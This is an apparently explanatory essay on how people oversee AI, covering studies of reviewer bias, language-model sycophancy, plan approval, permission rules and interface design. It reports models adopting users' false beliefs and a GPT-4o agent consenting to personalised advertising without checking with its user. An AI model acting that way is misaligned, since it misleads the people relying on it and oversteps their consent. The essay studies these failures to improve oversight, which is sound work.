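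More trust would help in some jobs. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They also made the separate mistake of treating the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, when two readers of the same scan may make the same errors. Calling the AI a teammate might correct the radiologists' under-reliance, but it would hardly teach them to give less weight to its agreement with them.

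### Skeptics and enthusiasts

People have their own attitudes to AI, whatever their employer calls it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. The researchers had actually written the AI's suggestions. Each worker judged ten suggestions as correct or incorrect, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

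A week earlier, about 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. The more skeptical ones accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those keen on AI.

Skeptics rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong, as signal detection theory predicts for people with a lower cut-off for rejecting. Whether a lower cut-off helps depends on how many suggestions are wrong. In this experiment more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than in most systems people use at work, so this result alone doesn't show that companies should give oversight jobs to skeptics.

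Suppose a skeptic flags 80% of wrong figures and 40% of right ones, while an enthusiast flags 60% and 20%. Both reviewers are equally good at telling wrong figures from right ones (d′ is about 1.1 for each).

| Share of figures that are wrong | Skeptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four in seven, as in the experiment | 71% | 69% |
| One in ten | 62% | 78% |

Skeptics still catch more errors when only one figure in ten is wrong, which may be worth the extra false alarms. But the experiment doesn't show that skeptics are better judges of which figures to doubt. Beck and colleagues measured people's attitudes rather than changing them, so we can't tell whether making an enthusiast more skeptical would have the same effect.

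Beck and colleagues randomly varied how much work it took to disagree with a suggestion. Half of the workers only had to mark it as incorrect, and the other half also had to type the correct value. Those who had to type a value flagged fewer suggestions. In the version published in Harvard Data Science Review, Beck and colleagues stress that these workers accepted more wrong suggestions. But these workers also rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), although there was no difference in accuracy once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics.

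With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy could rise by two points only if the false-alarm rate fell by at least five percentage points, and by more than the hit rate did. Some workers probably let errors through to avoid typing a correction. Others may have vaguely suspected that a suggestion was wrong, looked for a better value, found none and correctly kept the suggestion.

Nobody in the experiment was assigned to either stance, but the result may apply to both. A commander can reject a figure as "too high" without suggesting another, while a collaborator who objects is usually expected to propose an alternative. If the result carries over, collaborators would object less often, raising fewer false alarms but missing more errors. Where a missed error could be disastrous, people should be able to raise a doubt without having an answer ready.

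Workers' knowledge strongly affected how well they judged the AI's output. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. In one table, the AI's value was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly. Trusting the AI more would have helped workers with that table but hurt their judgement of the tables that broke the reporting rules.

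Workers whose first three AI suggestions were all wrong performed about the same afterwards as workers whose first three were all right. The researchers describe no feedback on those first answers, so a worker who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. A bonus for the most accurate 10% also had no clear effect.

### When the AI is too strict

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people correct the same mistake less when they think an AI made it. They recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece and showed each one a student's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI grading system had.

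The suggested grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The teachers then entered the grade they thought was right, and the researchers measured how far that grade was from the fair one.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
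|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the gap for harsh grades was 0.30 points (22%) larger with the AI label. For lenient grades, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

In the experiment described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, teachers shown a harsh grade raised it, on average, by roughly half of the three points it was short, but they raised it less when they thought it came from an AI. *AI blind spot* describes this as a lower likelihood of correcting harsh AI grades, but the experiment measured how close teachers came to the fair grade, not how many of them changed the suggested one.

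The teachers' response to the colleague's grades is at least as worrying. They could have found the fair grade by counting the correct answers, yet their grades were well over a point away from it even without the AI label. The researchers found that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested grade, so the AI label made an existing problem somewhat worse.

It isn't clear why the label mattered only for harsh grades. Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence, and the researchers estimate that how able teachers thought the grader was accounts for about 73% of the effect. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague even when it was strict, though the gap was smaller then. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label raised their opinion of the grader. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been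 justifying their choice.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the hope that people who are comfortable with AI will oversee it best.

An AI label doesn't always make people more deferential. The radiologists in the study by Sossavi and colleagues didn't simply defer to their AI, but they had received a summary of its usual mistakes. The teachers had no record of the grading system's performance. Knowing where a system tends to fail is more useful than being told in general to trust or distrust it, and people can know this under either stance.

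### How much an AI's agreement is worth

Language models tend to agree with a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are false, which researchers call sycophancy. This matters for oversight because a manager may state a figure, hear the AI agree, and mistake that for an independent opinion.

The value of the AI's agreement depends on how often it agrees with people who are wrong. By Bayes' rule,

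odds after agreement = odds before × (share of true claims it agrees with ÷ share of false claims it agrees with)

Suppose the manager is 70% sure that the maintenance contract runs all year, and the AI agrees with 95% of the manager's true claims. The AI's agreement should raise the manager's confidence to about 92% if it also agrees with 20% of the manager's false claims, but only to about 78% if it agrees with 64% of them.

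The higher figure is realistic for some models. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average after the user simply stated an opinion. The rate ranged from 46.6% for the most resistant model to 95.1% for the least resistant. It was about the same whether users described themselves as beginners or as advanced.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested which ways of stating an opinion influence language models most. They asked 14 models roughly 42,000 factual questions, such as trivia and school science, first without any opinion and then with a user's correct or incorrect answer, worded in 21 ways. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

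| Model's own answer | User's opinion | What the model did | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Switched to a wrong answer | 19.5% |
| Right | Right | Switched to a wrong answer | 4.5% |
| Wrong | Right | Switched to the right answer | 52.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Switched to the right answer | 9.6% |

(These are averages over models and topics.) A user who knows the answer can therefore improve the model's answers a lot by stating it. But stating a view doesn't help a user who wants to check it, because the model's answer partly repeats it.

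Collaborative wording did the most harm. When the user wrote that "we" think a wrong answer is correct and then asked what "we" think the answer is, the models' accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, to 28%. The next most harmful wording attributed the wrong answer to an expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points, so the drop was at most 16 points when the user began with "we think" but asked what "you" think. Seo and colleagues caution that a model asked what "we" think may be continuing the user's story instead of giving its own judgement.

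Wording that resembles a command made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy differed by at most two points between users saying they would evaluate the response and saying they always trusted AI expertise. The difference was no larger between urging the model not to let them down and telling it that it needn't be accurate. Users' stated confidence in their opinions mattered more, and models followed an opinion least when the user admitted to being unsure of it, whether it was right or wrong.

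Commanders do not necessarily get more honest answers, because orders often contain claims. *SWAY* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models were much more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and even more so when the statements were in the first person. The order "I know the contract runs all year, so enter twelve payments" contains a confident first-person statement. Either manager could instead ask "When does the maintenance contract end?", which gives the model no claim to agree with.

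### Telling the AI to push back

A manager might instead tell the AI not to agree too readily. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that such instructions work but have a drawback. They gave four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions, each with a claim endorsing a particular answer. The claim came either from the user or from a source the researchers described as reliable, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool.

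Instructions against sycophancy made the models less likely to adopt the user's answer. They also made the models less likely to adopt the reliable source's answer, even though the instructions mentioned only the user and the suggested answer was correct on half of the test questions. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87).

The models differed from each other in the same way. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Opus's low rate with users therefore isn't enough to make it the better partner, because a model that rejects the manager's false belief about the contract may also reject what the contract says.

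(The researchers deliberately chose wrong answers that another model found plausible, so these rates don't show how often either model gives in during ordinary use.)

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a cause inside two smaller models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Deferring to users and learning from evidence seem to depend partly on the same weights, so a user can't easily turn off one without affecting the other.

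Giving the model better evidence looks more promising than giving it a sterner instruction. When a user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than to the user's. Attaching the contract therefore gives a manager some protection against their own mistaken belief. The protection is incomplete because false claims attributed to reliable sources also swayed the models, and for most models a user's report of a tool's output was nearly as persuasive as the output itself.

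### Whether a commanded AI hides problems and a friendly one flatters

Shapira and colleagues found that a user's false claim swayed models about equally whether the models were told that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. This suggests the models weren't concealing their real answer to please the user, since they should then have given it to the grader. People sometimes have a similar worry that an AI under orders will keep bad news to itself.

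That is evidence against one kind of concealment, where a model withholds a better answer from the user. It doesn't show whether a model would mention a problem that nobody asked about. Every model in these experiments had a direct question to answer, whereas an AI told to roll last year's budget forward would have to mention the contract unprompted. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, found that the role people assign to a language model can change its outputs and decisions, so a model in the role of a partner might mention the contract more often than one in the role of a clerk, but none of these experiments tested that.

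There is better evidence that friendliness can do harm when it comes from the AI rather than the user. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in Nature by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that trains its AI to feel like a pleasant colleague could therefore make it less reliable. But a manager who is polite to a model isn't retraining it, and the experiments on wording varied confidence, authority and pressure but did not vary courtesy.

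Flattery may also be a separate problem from agreeing with false claims. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the weights behind factual sycophancy also make models praise a user's work too much or validate the user's personal judgements. An AI that correctly insists the contract ends in June might still overpraise the rest of the manager's budget.

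## How interface design steers people toward commanding or collaborating

Few people decide whether to command an AI or collaborate with it before they start working. A manager drafting a budget uses whatever is on the screen, and the layout makes some ways of working easier than others. Designers therefore influence how people oversee AI, whether or not they mean to.

### Empty boxes and named assistants

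The simplest design is a single box where the manager enters a complete order. It encourages command because the manager has to decide what to ask for before seeing anything, then has nothing to do until the sixty lines arrive. In between, the AI makes dozens of choices that the manager doesn't see, such as using last year's payments as a guide to next year's. Delegation interfaces reduce this problem by letting people spell out the risky steps and inspect the plan.

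A chat with a named assistant encourages a more collaborative manner. The manager can question a figure as easily as accept it, and the assistant's name and friendly tone make the chat feel like talking to a colleague. But the manager may still only give orders, as many people did in Ju and Aral's shared workspace.

A persona may also raise trust, since people trusted a language model more when Flathmann and colleagues presented it as a teammate. But the manager learns nothing about the maintenance contract from a name. A link from each figure to its source would help the manager more in checking the figures, and it would work just as well beside a plain box with no persona.

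### Approving actions and approving plans

Other designs make the agent wait for the person to approve single actions or, before work starts, to review the whole plan. Claude Code has both checks, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions.

Anthropic takes the 3% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and its experiment with 1,053 testers supports that. The gap between the two rates is much weaker evidence that people judge plans better. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the plans or actions were actually wrong, and a rejection rate depends on that as well as on the reviewer:

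share rejected = eH + (1 − e)F

Here e is the share of proposals that are wrong, and H and F are again the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose someone judges actions and plans equally well, rejecting 80% of wrong proposals and 2% of sound ones. They would reject 3% of actions if about 1.3% were wrong, and 39% of plans if about 47% were wrong.

Plans also give users more to object to. If a plan has 16 steps and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, they will reject about 39% of plans, even if they look at each step no more closely than they would at a prompt. And people reject plans for reasons that have little to do with errors, such as preferring another approach or realising from the plan that their request was vague.

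If only 10% of plans were wrong, users would have to reject at least 32% of the sound ones to reach an overall rejection rate of 39%. They would then be more suspicious of plans, but not necessarily better at judging them. A fair test would put the same flaw, such as a step that deletes live data, in a plan for some people and in an approval prompt for others, and also count how often each group rejected sound work.

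People are still likely to give plans more thought than prompts, because they review a plan once, before the work begins, and can see what each step is for, whereas prompts interrupt them dozens of times, often while they are busy with something else. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. But a plan can't show what the agent will run into later, so people need to check the result even after approving a good plan.

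Frequent prompts also lead people to get rid of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules are narrow, but 5% of users allow any command, and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two percentages are of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

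A design that seems to give people control over every action leads many of them to give up most of that control in one step. A rule someone writes to get through one tedious afternoon will still approve commands months later, in projects they never considered.

### Editing a plan before the work starts

Reviewing a plan comes closer to collaboration when people can change it. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a research prototype of an agent that uses a web browser, shows its plan as a list of steps. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps before the agent begins, and can interrupt it or take over the browser later. With a design like this, our manager could add the step "look up when each contract ends".

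*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes shared planning as one of the more sophisticated ways to oversee an agent, compared with pop-up suggestions or a split screen with confirm and reject buttons. The paper contrasts Cocoa, where people actively shape the process, with CowPilot, whose agent asks for help when it gets stuck. The difference matters for the maintenance contract, because an AI that has copied twelve payments from last year isn't stuck and would have no reason to ask for help.

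*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can take part in planning, in carrying out the plan, or both. In a simulated environment, 248 people used an assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The researchers chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed.

Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the others had to use it unchanged. The researchers also varied whether participants checked each action as the assistant carried out the plan. Those who checked could let the action go ahead, give feedback, or choose a different action themselves. The table shows how often the task was completed correctly.

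| | Assistant carried out the plan alone | Person checked each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan used unchanged | 54% | 53% |
| Person could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant, but the averages combine improvements on some tasks with declines on others. Editing improved one of the flawed plans but made another slightly worse, and it lowered the average quality of each of the three correct plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Checking each action helped most with planning a trip, where the plan was correct but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that broke the user's requirements. Success on that task rose from about 5% to about 22%, so most people who checked still got a wrong result.

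He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. The published averages imply that people who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of the flawed ones and the same share of the correct ones, which puts their signal-detection sensitivity (d′) at about zero. Being able to edit the plans didn't make people's trust more accurate.

This result is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers asked them about the outcome but judged their trust by the quality of the plan. One "flawed" plan succeeded 78% of the time when the assistant ran it alone, while the "correct" trip plan succeeded only 6% of the time. Someone who trusted the first and doubted the second would have been right about the likely outcomes but scored as wrong on both.

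The clearest case of misplaced trust involved a request to make two currency transactions. The assistant could perform only one action per step, but the plan put both transactions into one step. The assistant therefore skipped one, and every attempt with the unedited plan failed. About 85% of the people who had to use the plan without editing it trusted it. Even when people could edit it, only 10% to 13% of attempts succeeded.

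The plan's wording was correct, so to see the problem, people had to remember from the tutorial how the assistant turned steps into actions. Olson and Sarter's pilots had similar trouble when a reasonable instruction made the automation do something they didn't expect. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step, so people can see what their edits will do. In our example, "enter 12 payments, July to June" might appear beside the line "renew existing contracts", which would give the manager a much better chance of remembering that the contract ends in June.

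People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The researchers had expected the study to last thirty minutes, but they paid those who did both jobs for an extra ten. People were less confident about whichever stage they took part in. Those who did neither job were in the position closest to that of someone with a single box. They were the most confident, although 46% of their tasks came out wrong.

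The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are a poor guide to how agents perform today. The damage that edits did to correct plans may be a more lasting problem, because as an AI's plans improve, any given edit becomes more likely to make one worse. However, the participants were online workers dealing with invented accounts, so they rarely had a chance to know things that the AI didn't, as a manager may when editing a plan for their own budget.

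### When nobody changes the settings

A default setting determines the stance of everyone who doesn't choose one. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions, people who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some got a one-time offer to switch. Everyone else on the affected plans was still commanding Claude, but went from approving single actions to mostly watching, or not watching. In October 2026, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

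For routine work this is probably an improvement, because the automated classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. At companies that adopted auto mode, its users also completed about 25% more code changes, though the most productive programmers may have been the most eager to switch. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when a change to live systems could do serious damage, but with auto mode as the default, that review happens only if someone remembers to ask for it.

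Administrators can set the mode for everyone, which moves some of this burden from the individual to the organisation. Auto mode goes back to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. This brings people in when something is more likely to be wrong, which uses their attention better than asking about every command.

Agents also run into defaults that other companies have chosen. Tang and colleagues tested agents on 16 kinds of "dark pattern", deceptive designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, that push users toward choices they might not otherwise make. In one case, a GPT-4o agent was subscribing to a content creator for a user when a misleading question made it appear that the subscription required consent to personalised advertising. The agent consented without checking with the user. Agents often failed to recognise such designs, and even when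 they did, they tended to put finishing the task first.

The researchers then had people supervise an agent in a "watch mode", where they could observe, approve or veto its actions. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of the deceptive designs, but it increased people's mental load and narrowed their attention. Suppose an agent visits the maintenance supplier's website to download our manager's contract, and the page has a ticked box for automatic renewal. A manager following the agent's clicks may look only at the download button.

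### Advice and information

Interfaces also differ in whether they show people what to do or what is happening. Aviation researchers call these command displays and status displays. The term "command display" is confusing here because the computer gives the instructions. For the budget, a command display might show a recommendation to approve twelve maintenance payments, while a status display might show that the contract ends on 30 June.

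Nadine Sarter, who ran the consent experiments with Olson, compared status and command displays in a study of ice on aircraft. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group flew without an aid, one had a status display and one had a command display. According to *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice.

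The status display showed pilots where the ice was, and the command display showed them how to respond. Both were right 70% of the time. Mistakes were dangerous because a stall caused by ice on the tail requires nearly the opposite response to one caused by ice on the wings.

Both displays helped pilots when the information was right, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. Bragg and colleagues illustrate this with how often the aircraft stalled, but they don't give separate stall rates for the two displays.

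| Aid | Approaches ending in a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

If these rates held for all the approaches, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of them (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), so they would have been safer without it. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match flying without it. The figures may come from only some of the approaches, so 83% is a rough estimate. Still, an aid can be right much more often than it is wrong and do harm overall if people follow its mistakes.

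Wrong information was most harmful with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, think a command display may be better when pilots have to act at once, as in a stall, even if the advice is sometimes wrong. They favour a status display if there is time to think or if a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

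A manager preparing a budget has plenty of time, so by this reasoning they should see the contract's end date before any recommendation. This agrees with the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which a full argument with a verdict did harm when the AI was wrong, but quotations did not. However, the quotations were real evidence, whereas the icing status display showed the system's conclusion about where the ice was, and pilots who believed a wrong conclusion still chose a wrong response. An AI's summary of a contract is more like the status display, so the manager also needs a link to the contract.

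### Making people think before they accept

An interface can make it easier or harder to accept an answer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) borrows a method from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements at the moment of decision. Doctors do this with checklists and pauses.

The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time, gave suggestions with explanations. In the ordinary designs, these appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

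The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced the harm from wrong advice but didn't eliminate it, since people with no AI did much better on the same questions. They also didn't improve overall accuracy. People seem to have made slightly less use of good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, they answered correctly about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with the ordinary ones. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one, as with the two reviewers at the start.

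The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the results don't specifically support making people judge first. Designers might be able to use a button, which is less trouble than a compulsory answer, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between the designs.

Forcing takes time. Suppose the 30-second wait alone reduces how often people follow wrong advice from 64% to 48%. Over 100 decisions, the waits add up to 50 minutes. If 25 of the AI's suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, people follow about four fewer of them, so each mistake avoided takes about 12 minutes of waiting. If only one suggestion in 100 is wrong, each mistake avoided takes about five hours. A company would accept that delay to prevent a fatal drug dose, but not to fix a typing error in a travel budget. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using forcing only for the small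 share of decisions where it is likely to make a substantial difference.

When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a similar pattern, that people in more than 100 studies generally preferred to avoid mental effort. A company that chooses its software by asking staff which version they like may therefore choose the one that makes them worst at catching mistakes.

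People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from the forcing designs but also disliked them more. In this group, the share who followed wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

A gentler approach leaves the person to complete part of the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies in which people received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced people's reliance on incorrect suggestions. The AI in our example could list the twelve payments and leave a blank for the contract's end date, which the manager would have to look up.

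### Warnings, protocols and training

The easiest remedy to implement is a sentence warning people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples for an invented disease. A systematically biased AI helped them with 60 images, and then they classified 25 more alone.

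In one experiment, researchers told some people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The people who heard about errors followed fewer wrong suggestions. They also picked up less of the AI's bias, which can persist in people's decisions after they stop using the AI. A general warning about errors and bias also led people to pick up less of the bias. Earlier studies by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute discuss, found no difference between the two ways of stating accuracy, so the wording may not matter in every setting.

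In the last experiment, people who received the AI's help, even with a warning, made more errors than people who worked without it. A warning gives people a general reason for doubt but doesn't help them decide which suggestion to doubt. If our manager's screen shows the notice "AI can make mistakes" above all sixty lines, the maintenance line looks no more suspicious than the rest.

Employers can also prescribe how people work with AI, or try to change how people think about it. Microsoft researchers tried both with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026, *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*). The employees worked in pairs to write a plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and then have Copilot write a first draft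 from the transcript.

Documents from pairs given the prescribed method scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for pairs who chose their own method. Only 71 of the 97 pairs given the method produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 who chose their own. Many pairs had trouble following the prescribed instructions, and 23 of the 62 whose behaviour the researchers could classify never met.

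The effect on quality may be smaller than it looks. A language model graded the documents and tended to give longer ones higher marks. Adjusting for length reduced the difference from 5.0 points to 3.3. All the pairs with the prescribed method worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, so tiredness or technical problems could account for some of the gap.

Later that day, each employee wrote a document alone. Before writing, those who had used the prescribed method received training that presented AI as a "thought partner", while the others learned about Copilot's features and how to write basic prompts. The "thought partner" group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the others 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The "thought partner" group had more perfect scores (77% compared with 62%), but Farach and colleagues chose that measure after seeing that most documents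 had received the maximum score. More than half of that group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the others, so its weaker writers may have dropped out.

The training may not have changed anyone's stance either. Agreement with the idea of AI as a thought partner rose by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.08 in the other group, and this difference could also be due to chance. The training material was mixed, since it also compared AI to a "smart intern", and interns take orders. The researchers measured the quality of documents and planted no errors in Copilot's drafts, so the experiment can't show whether either group would have caught a mistake.

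The experiment gives employers a reason to be cautious, because a procedure that looks sensible can still fail if people don't have time to finish it. A finance department that wants managers to list every contract before they open the AI's draft should first watch a few managers try it to see whether they can finish in the time available.
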